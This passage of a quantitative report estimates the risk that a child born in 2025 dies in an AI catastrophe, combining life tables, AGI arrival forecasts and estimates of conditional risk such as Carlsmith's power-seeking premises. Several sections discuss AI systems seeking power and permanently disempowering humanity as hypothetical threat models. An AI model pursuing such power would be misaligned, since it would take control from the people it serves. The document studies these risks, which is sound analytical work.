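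A calculation to 2100 must also include the chance that the child reaches 75. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* shows that, at 2023 death rates, 62,797 of every 100,000 American boys and 75,248 of every 100,000 girls would reach that age. That is about 69% of all children. If death rates instead fall by about 0.75% a year, which roughly reproduces the official cohort life expectancy, the figure rises to about 79% (own arithmetic).

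British children have a better chance, probably between 85% and 90% (this report's estimate, based on their longer life expectancy). The Health Foundation, a British charity, reports projections that 96% of women and 94% of men born in the UK in 2005 will reach 60. Of those born a century earlier, 66% of women and 59% of men lived that long.

Worldwide figures are more readily available for age 65. According to UN estimates in IndexMundi's *World*, 81.7% of girls and 74.1% of boys would reach 65 at 2020 death rates. The UN made these estimates in 2019, before the pandemic. They are period figures, and Our World in Data's *Share of men expected to survive to the age of 65* (2026) warns that such figures do not reflect the mortality a person experiences over a lifetime. If death rates stayed constant and three quarters of those who reach 65 also reached 75, about 58% of the world's children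 would live to 75. The improvement assumed above for the United States would raise this to about 70% (own arithmetic).

### Dying of something else first

Actuaries speak of competing risks when one cause of death can prevent another. Leaving this out for deaths from AI was the mistake that nostalgebraist found in the 2022 spreadsheet. To allow for it, multiply each year's risk by the chance that the person would still be alive:

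chance of dying in the catastrophe = the sum, over every year t, of r(t) × d × S(t)

Here r(t) is the probability that the catastrophe happens in year t, and S(t) is the probability that the child survives all other causes of death until then. In years when S(t) is close to 1, it hardly changes the result.

The following table applies the formula to the invented arrival forecast from earlier, assuming a conditional risk of 10%, no lag, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. It compares a child born in 2025 with a person who was 60 that year. The chances of survival are averages for each period, calculated for this report from 2023 American death rates.

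| Period | Risk of catastrophe | Child still alive | 60-year-old still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 2.0% | 99% | 98% |
| 2031–2040 | 2.5% | 99% | 87% |
| 2041–2060 | 2.0% | 98% | 47% |
| 2061–2100 | 1.5% | 88% | 1% |
| Chance of dying in it | 8.0% if certain to be alive | 7.8% | 5.1% |

Allowing for other causes of death lowers the child's risk by only about 3%, from 8.0% to 7.8%, but it lowers the 60-year-old's risk by more than a third. The child's reduction would be even smaller if death rates fell. For a newborn, the choice of d matters far more, since changing it from 1 to 0.5 halves the risk.

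The correction grows if the danger comes late or the lags are long. If the whole 8% risk were spread evenly over 2061 to 2100, the child's chance of dying in the catastrophe would be about 7.1% and the older person's less than 0.1%.

### The chance of dying and the years lost

A probability of death counts a death at 5 and a death at 74 equally. Expected years of life lost also takes into account how much longer the person would have lived. It equals the chance of dying in the catastrophe in each period times the average number of years the person would otherwise have had left, summed over all periods.

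In the example, the child loses about 4.7 years of life in expectation and the 60-year-old about 0.8 (own arithmetic, again using 2023 American death rates). The child is one and a half times as likely to die in the catastrophe but loses more than five times as many years in expectation, because a child who dies in it loses about 60 years on average and the older person about 16. The 4.7 years are an average over many futures, and in most of them the child loses nothing.

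Measuring the harm in years lost also gives more weight to early catastrophes. Those before 2041 account for 58% of the child's chance of dying but 69% of the years lost. If early arrival is linked to higher risk, that link is therefore even more important for a child.

### If AI also decides how long people live

The calculation so far has assumed that a child who escapes the catastrophe lives an ordinary lifespan. But AI that changes the world enough to endanger everyone might also cure diseases and slow ageing. In that case, the life tables would apply only to a future without such AI.

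In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and counts only the expected years of life of people who already exist.

Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. This is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases expected years of life when:

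(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit of 20 extra years of life. The average person would then have 60 years left after a successful launch, and the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

A newborn has more years to lose. With 87 years remaining, a figure between the American and British cohort figures, the break-even risk is 1 − 87/1,400, or about 94%. If AI adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 1 − 87/107, or about 19%. The last row of the table uses the 23 remaining years that American death rates imply for a 60-year-old. The calculations for the newborn and the 60-year-old are this report's own.

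| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 87 | 94% | 19% |
| Average person alive | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| Person of 60 | 23 | 98% | 46% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of age, because the 87-year figure includes future medical progress and Bostrom's 40-year figure does not. With the worldwide period life expectancy of 73.8 years, the newborn's thresholds would be about 95% and 21%. Either way, age makes little difference if success brings an enormously long life, but a large difference if it brings a modest one.

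Bostrom's formula can also account for quality of life. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life before it, the threshold for a newborn who gains 20 extra years would rise from 19% to about 59% (own arithmetic).

None of this lowers the risk of catastrophe. A child with an 8% chance of dying because of AI still has that chance even if AI might also let them live 1,400 years. Both the possible benefit and the size of the loss matter when deciding whether the risk is worth taking. A child who dies in a catastrophe may lose centuries of life that a good outcome would have brought.

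### What the break-even figure leaves out

A threshold of 94% applies to the risk of death, not the risk of losing control. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone, so the highest tolerable risk of building one could be as high as 100%. On Greenblatt's estimate, even a certain takeover would kill only half of the people now alive. But such a high risk would be tolerable only if the survivors also got very long lives. If they had ordinary lifespans under AI control, a certain takeover would halve the newborn's expected years and bring no benefit.

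The simple model also leaves out the choice of when to launch. Bostrom adds this by letting the risk fall as safety research advances, so the best launch date depends on how fast people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. His formula then gives a best delay of about eight months for the average person, who has 40 years left to live. For a newborn with 87 years left, the best delay is about seven years (own arithmetic).

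Even seven years is probably too short for a newborn. The formula assumes the same risk of dying every year, which for a life expectancy of 87 years is about 1.1%. The actual risk for a ten-year-old American is about 0.01% a year, so a child loses very little by waiting in the early decades. Bostrom accepts that the young can wait longer than the old. He also argues that older people's reason to wait for their grandchildren's sake may be roughly canceled out by younger people's reason not to wait, for their parents' sake.

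The very high thresholds also depend on valuing distant centuries of life. Bostrom discusses the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. At the American death rates of 2023, a newborn can expect about 66.2 years of life before age 70. At the death rates Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, this would rise only to about 68.3. If later years counted for nothing and the quality of life stayed the same, the newborn's break-even risk would be about 3% instead of 94% (own arithmetic). Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue later life only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. But a parent who accepts the full-life view only in part could still find 94% far too high. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

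Ordinary medical research may also make very long lives possible. If it gave a newborn a 20% chance of reaching the same 1,400 years, the expected lifespan without superintelligence would be about 350 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 75% (own arithmetic). This possibility matters more for a newborn than for a 60-year-old, because a newborn has decades to wait for such treatments. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer to develop superintelligence.

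The model counts every outcome in which people survive as an improvement. That would include a future in which AI, or the people who control it, kept others alive in misery, unless the quality weights were set very low.

A more basic objection is that people care about more than how many good years they get. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for counting only people who already exist, and for replacing what those people want with an estimate of their well-being. His guess, not based on a survey, is that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Such a refusal could reflect wishes the model cannot capture. A parent may want the child to have children of their own, or want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

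Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis leaves the interests of future generations to later work and does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom still objects, because he fears that people in power will treat the results as advice and because Bostrom does not discuss consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent before a dangerous operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A child born in 2025 will not be an adult until 2043 and could have no say in a decision made before then.

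## Arrival dates and the tails of the distribution

The arrival distribution describes how likely a child born in 2025 is to be at school, or close to retirement, when transformative AI arrives. Few forecasters publish a full distribution. They usually give a handful of dates, so anyone who wants a probability for every year has to estimate the rest.

### From three dates to a curve

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Its eighth wave, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any desk job better than most professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive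 by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2047.

The quartiles cover only the futures in which AGI comes this century, so each has to be multiplied by 80%:

F(2039) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

F(2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

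F(2065) = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

F(2100) = 80%

These experts think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by around 2057, when F reaches 50% (own arithmetic), rather than by 2050. The date is later because F includes a one-in-five chance of no AGI before 2100.

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to spread the probability evenly between consecutive dates. By the end of 2043, when the child has turned 18, four of the eleven years between 2039 and 2050 have passed, so F(2043) is 20% plus four elevenths of another 20%, or about 27%. With a conditional risk of 10% and no lag, the risk is 2.7% by the end of 2043 and 8% by 2100.

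However one joins the points, F(2043) must lie between 20% and 40%, and the risk by age 18 between 2% and 4%. The figure for 2100 stays the same. The first years are harder to estimate, since the survey fixes the total up to 2039 but not how much of it comes before 2030. An even spread gives 7% by the end of 2030, but a person with exactly the same quartiles could believe 2% or 15%.

The multiplication is also a slight simplification, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the expert with the median answer to the other. If the people who doubt that AGI will come this century also give the latest dates, the curve only approximates what any one of them believes.

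### What the panel forecast

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Falling short in a single occupation could delay AGI in this sense for years. A system that a company kept for its own use would not qualify, and AI could become dangerous long before it met the standard.

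The panel forecast whether more than half of LEAP's own panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could happen well after AGI arrives. If AGI killed everyone within weeks, no panel would be left to agree, so the literal answer would be no in exactly the futures that a parent is asking about. Probably few panelists took the question so literally.

Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI. It uses the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society, with electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching Level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, whereas the AGI question implies about 22% by 2040 (own arithmetic). Part of the gap may come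 from using averages for one question and medians for the other, since a few very confident people raise an average but hardly move a median. AI might also transform the world without beating professionals at every desk job. If the conditional risk is 10%, the AGI question implies a 2.2% risk by 2040 and the Richter Scale question implies 3.5%.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, gives much earlier dates. Its model begins with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated the Automated Coder's arrival date in three ways.

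Their favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that AI already doubled their speed, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030 (own arithmetic). The evidence for today's speed-up is poor. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards. Anthropic staff reported an average of about 4 in an internal survey, but they probably exaggerated.

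The second method uses revenue, which at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. The forecasters extend that curve and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The third uses METR's measurements of how long a human would need for the coding tasks that an AI can complete. Its weakness is that nobody knows what task length would indicate an Automated Coder, or whether the trend should stay exponential or grow faster than that.

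The model runs each method separately, then mixes the results, with the most weight on coding uplift. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share a model of computing power and research, and the same person guessed the inputs. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

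Each forecaster then adjusted the result by judgement. In August 2026 their dates for an Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The shape of the curve matters more here than it did for LEAP because Lifland's last two dates are so far apart. Spreading the probability evenly between 2030 and 2070 puts F(2043) at 64%. If each doubling of the waiting time is equally likely to bring the Automated Coder, F(2043) is about 75% (own arithmetic). The second shape better fits the view that the Automated Coder will come soon unless something goes badly wrong with the forecast.

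An Automated Coder is not yet transformative AI. The model then predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers obsolete, followed by an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project treats as AGI.

The dates for both moved sharply in the autumn. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Even Kokotajlo, in his August forecast, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Their estimates of the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If the risk of catastrophe given expert-level AI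 is 10%, those estimates imply a risk of 3.5% to 6.5% before the child turns three, compared with about 0.3% from LEAP's curve (own arithmetic).

Some readers of METR's report changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

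### Moving the dates and moving the total

The arrival dates from LEAP and the AI Futures Project seem far apart, and how much the gap matters depends on the window. The next table keeps the conditional risk at 10%, with no lag, and changes one input at a time. The early dates are invented quartiles of 2029, 2032 and 2040. Like LEAP's quartiles, they apply only if AGI comes this century. All of the risks are this report's own calculations.

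| Dates if AGI comes | Chance that it comes by 2100 | Risk by age 18 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's (median 2050) | 80% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| Early (median 2032) | 80% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| LEAP's (median 2050) | 60% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Early (median 2032) | 60% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| LEAP's (median 2050) | 95% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| Early (median 2032) | 95% | 7.2% | 9.5% |

Moving the median arrival date for AGI 18 years earlier more than doubles the risk during childhood but leaves the lifetime risk unchanged. The lifetime risk is directly proportional to the probability that AGI arrives at all, whatever the dates.

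In practice, a person who comes to expect AGI in the early 2030s will probably also think it less likely that the century ends without it. But this can't raise the lifetime risk much. Increasing the chance of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 100% raises the risk only from 8% to 10%, while lowering that chance to 20% cuts the risk to 2%.

The dates also affect how much risk a parent should think remains if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2043. Someone who had accepted LEAP's curve would then give AGI a 72% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the remaining risk at 7.2%, only slightly below the original 8%. Someone who had accepted the early dates would have seen most of the likely years pass and would put the remaining risk at 4.9% (own arithmetic).

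### What fills the late tail

Lifland's August forecast gives an even chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but a 10% chance that it won't arrive by October 2070. His earlier forecast in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, had a longer tail, with a 90% date of 2085.

The ranges were wider still for superintelligence, a later milestone. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's range between the 10th and 90th percentiles reportedly ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo's range is hard to reconcile with his statement of 30 December 2025 that he gave only a 6% chance to there being no AGI by 2050. Both can be true only if, in at least 4% of futures, AI reaches the level of the best experts by 2050 but then takes well over a century to become superintelligent (own arithmetic). The long range may therefore be raw output from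 the model rather than his considered view. The August figures can't settle this because they cover only coding.

The distribution has a late tail partly because the technology may prove harder than the trends suggest. Companies could run short of chips, electricity, money or training data. The AI Futures Project says current methods may lack the ability to learn continually on the job and to learn from as few examples as people need. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives 2034 as his median date for AI able to do 90% of knowledge work. He says progress may slow near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. He also keeps some probability for dates after 2045 because he may be wrong about everything.

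Progress could also stop for non-technical reasons. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions, all necessary for AI to do most human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Five were technical, and the other five were avoiding events that could delay such AI. In a world otherwise on track for it, they gave a 30% chance that war would delay it beyond 2043, 30% that regulation would, 10% that pandemics would, 10% that AI itself would, perhaps because advanced systems warned people to slow down, and 5% that a severe depression would. These estimates give a 38% chance of avoiding all five delays (own arithmetic).

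The five technical steps lowered Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate more than the other five did. The technical steps' probabilities multiply to about 1%, mostly because the pair gave only a 16% chance that running costs would fall far enough. Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. The result will be too low if some steps can be bypassed, or if success at one makes the others likelier than the forecaster allows. They considered both problems and thought they had avoided them. Their standard is also much higher than the AI Futures Project's, since an AI that could run a research laboratory but not a building site would fail it.

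A delay in AI's arrival would lower the risk during childhood more than the risk over a lifetime. If a war delayed every date in LEAP's curve by ten years, the risk by age 18 would fall from 2.7% to 1.1%, but the risk by 2100 would fall only from 8.0% to 7.4% (own arithmetic). A delay would have to last for most of the century to lower the lifetime risk substantially. A lasting technical barrier, a ban that held, or a collapse from which industry did not recover could cause a delay that long.

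LEAP's tail should include the possibility that people deliberately slow AI development, but the AI Futures Project's should not, because its forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The remaining reason is that the forecaster's model may be wrong. The AI Futures Project's model behind *AI 2027* did not properly account for software research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and it also contained a bug. The project has since made its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it corrected the model's treatment of AI research. Lifland had already chosen a later date than the old model gave, because he suspected mistakes he could not identify.

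Halstead made the same kind of adjustment in August 2026. His version of the model gave nearly a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, and lowered it to 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a later date. Errors can also be in the other direction, as the project found in November, when progress turned out to be faster than any pace to which its model had given a significant probability.

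For a 75-year window, this allowance for error can matter more than the median. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 99% chance of transformative AI by 2100, with a median of 2030. Moving that median to 2035 would hardly change the 99%. But if she also thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the chance of arrival by 2100 would then be 50%, her overall figure drops to 84%. If transformative AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe once it arrives, the lifetime risk falls from 9.9% to 8.4% (own arithmetic).

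Data can't do much to test the number in that example either. The AI Futures Project suggests the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far, and says it would never confidently extend the trend in task length for thirty years. Nearly all of the probability that LEAP assigns to the years after 2056 lies beyond that limit. Forecasts for those decades rest on general beliefs about technology and society, and careful modelling of the next few years does little to make them more reliable.

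### One person's uncertainty and many people's medians

A range of dates can describe how unsure one person is, or how far many people's best guesses differ. At a summit of AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran only from 2031 to 2036. Each person had given the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, so the narrow range does not imply that they were nearly certain of AGI by 2040. Each person's distribution might have had a tail reaching into the next century. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's ranges, by contrast, each describe one person's uncertainty.

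LEAP's quartiles also describe individual uncertainty, in this case a typical expert's. Its 25% date, 2039, is the median of the experts' own 25% dates, so it doesn't reflect how much they disagree with one another. Someone who trusts all the experts equally and wants to account for that disagreement has to pool their full distributions.

Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2037, another is sure that it will arrive between 2061 and 2070, and each considers every year in their range equally likely. Averaging their median dates gives about 2049, a year that both rule out. Pooling instead averages their probabilities, so each year in the two ranges gets 5%, and F(2043) is 50%. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about eight years for each forecaster and about forty years for the pooled distribution.

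The general rule is that the variance of the pooled dates (the average squared distance from their mean) has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means

The second part is never negative, so disagreement can only make the pool wider than its members are on average. The probability of no arrival by 2100 has to be treated separately, because that outcome has no date. If one forecaster gives it 5% and the other 40%, the pooled probability is 22.5%. A single confident sceptic is enough to give the pool a substantial tail, even if the median hardly changes.

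One way to pool forecasts is to take a weighted geometric average of the odds, which means turning each probability into odds (80% becomes 4 to 1), multiplying them together and taking the appropriate root. Epoch AI, a research institute, once combined a set of older forecasts this way and got 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100.

Averaging probabilities and taking the geometric average of odds can give different estimates for the tail. If one person puts arrival by 2100 at 99% and another at 50%, the plain average is 74.5%. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, which have a geometric average of about 10 to 1, or 91%. At a conditional risk of 10%, the lifetime risk is 7.5% by the first method and 9.1% by the second (own arithmetic). Geometric averaging gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, which makes sense if they know something the others don't, but the plain average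 is safer if they are overconfident.

### How the forecasts have moved

A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much an answer could depend on the wording. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The dates ought to be close together, since a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. A median of 2047 makes arrival within the child's lifetime more likely than not, whereas a child born in 2025 would be 91 in 2116. The answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

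In a paper published the same year, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected transformative AGI to be far more likely after 2043 than before, and reportedly put its probability at about 41% by 2100. If its arrival carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, their numbers imply a 0.04% risk by the time the child is 18 and a 4.1% risk by 2100, which is half of what LEAP's forecast implies (own arithmetic). On their view, a parent could have almost ignored the danger during childhood, even though the lifetime risk was considerable.

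Individual forecasters have left a clearer record than surveys because the same person answers each time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 in 2022. During 2025 it moved later, to December 2030. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then moved later, to 2035, by January 2026.

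In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. If its arrival carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is about 2.2% by the end of 2043 and 6.7% by 2100. By January 2026 he thought AGI more likely than not by 2035, which puts the risk by 2043 above 5%. The lifetime risk cannot exceed 10%, even if AGI is certain to arrive. His change in forecast therefore more than doubled the risk during childhood but raised the lifetime risk by at most half (own arithmetic).

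Forecast arrival dates moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. LEAP found a smaller shift in the same direction. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level they expected AI to reach on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

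LEAP's dates are probably already too late. The panel's median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic came six months later, so it could not have influenced the panel. A new survey might well bring the 2050 estimate forward by many years. The 80% estimate, which determines the lifetime risk, could change much less.

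## The probability of catastrophe once transformative AI exists

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive draw on some measurements, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Forecasters have much less evidence about the conditional risk, q, because nobody has yet built a transformative AI and seen what followed. They estimate q by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps, looking at cases that seem similar, or working backwards from an estimate of the overall risk. Their answers range from well under 1% to nearly 100%.

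### A chain of premises

The 7.9% in the 2022 calculation of a young man's risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The report covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. It divides the danger from these systems into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

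| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
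| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give the overall risk by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The first premise is about timing, so it belongs in the arrival distribution. Without it, the product is 7.9%, which is the conditional risk.

This 7.9% still counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, so a system built in 2065 would have five years to cause one. Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise his numbers, so 7.9% is probably slightly too low for a child's risk up to 2100. The event is also a permanent loss of control, which need not kill anyone. If a takeover kills half of all people on average, as Greenblatt guesses, a conditional risk of 7.9% means about a 4% chance of death for the child.

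Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can together change the estimate considerably. Raising each of the last five by ten percentage points (capping the final one at 100%) gives a conditional risk of 17%, while lowering each by ten points gives 3% (own arithmetic). When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six premises, the overall risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but did not say which premises had changed. If he kept the 65% for timing, his new conditional risk was above 15%.

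Carlsmith's chain of six premises, like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten conditions, may give too low a probability, partly because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-premise version and got almost the same result, though he was already used to the longer one. The premises may also be more closely linked than his numbers reflect. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, then testing, regulation and early warnings would all have failed, which would be a reason to expect the next defence to fail too. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false.

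*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the paper's framing. It argues that people give lower estimates of risk when asked how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe than when asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose that reaching safety requires a working method of alignment, its use by every leading developer, and no serious misuse. Someone who cautiously gave each an 80% chance would put the chance of safety at 51% and the risk at 49%. Under this second framing, caution about each step raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it.

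A chain can also allow for more than one route to disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that, if they are right at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄). The conditional risk is then:

q = p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

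If all four probabilities are 50%, q is 37.5% and the overall risk is about 19%. If arrival is certain, with p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%, the overall risk is again about 20%, but q is also about 20%. Both sets of numbers are the economists' illustrations. An overall risk of 20% is therefore compatible with very different opinions about how dangerous the technology is.

### Comparison with other cases

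Insurers begin with a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one in question. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to find such classes for superhuman AI. The averages below are for the first fifty years and are weighted by how relevant he judged each measure.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 6.7% |
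| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes.

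The figure for inventions shows how much depends on the method. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but a rate of exactly zero would be too confident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a harmless invention to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is:

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

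With seven inventions this is about 6%, and with 80 it is about 0.6%. These are close to the ends of his range, which depends on whether he counts broad categories of invention or individual inventions. Adding one extinction and one harmless invention instead would nearly double both results (own arithmetic). We can't tell from the historical record which is right, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

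A high estimate has to be based mainly on what humans did to other animals, and a very low one on asteroids and similar dangers. AI could work against attempts to stop it, unlike an asteroid, but people choose how to build it, which was not true of early humans. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, and got averages of 16% to 26%, far above his averages for extinction. Reference classes therefore suggest that a child is more likely to live in a world where AI holds much of the power than to be killed by it.

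The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinct animals and past industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff agrees that AI is unprecedented and offers his numbers only as a starting point. They vary so widely that they seem more useful for showing that 5% is not an absurd value of q than for choosing between 1% and 10%.

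### Asking for the conditional risk

The simplest method is to ask people what they expect to happen once the AI exists. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the pandemic forecasts described earlier, did this in a follow-up survey. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median forecasts for human extinction by 2100. The domain experts here are AI specialists.

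| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction, if the world economy has a year of growth above 15% by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of conditional risk halves when the milestone changes from AGI to very fast growth, so a value of q applies only to the milestone for which it was given. Given AGI by 2070, the experts put the risk of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. Most of the danger that the superforecasters saw would therefore come after 2100, when a child born in 2025 turns 75.

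A question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a much shorter time limit. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2%, with 142 people taking part. This is the probability of extinction within five years of AGI, given that AGI is developed, so it leaves out slower disasters and any that some people survive.

### Figures that already include arrival

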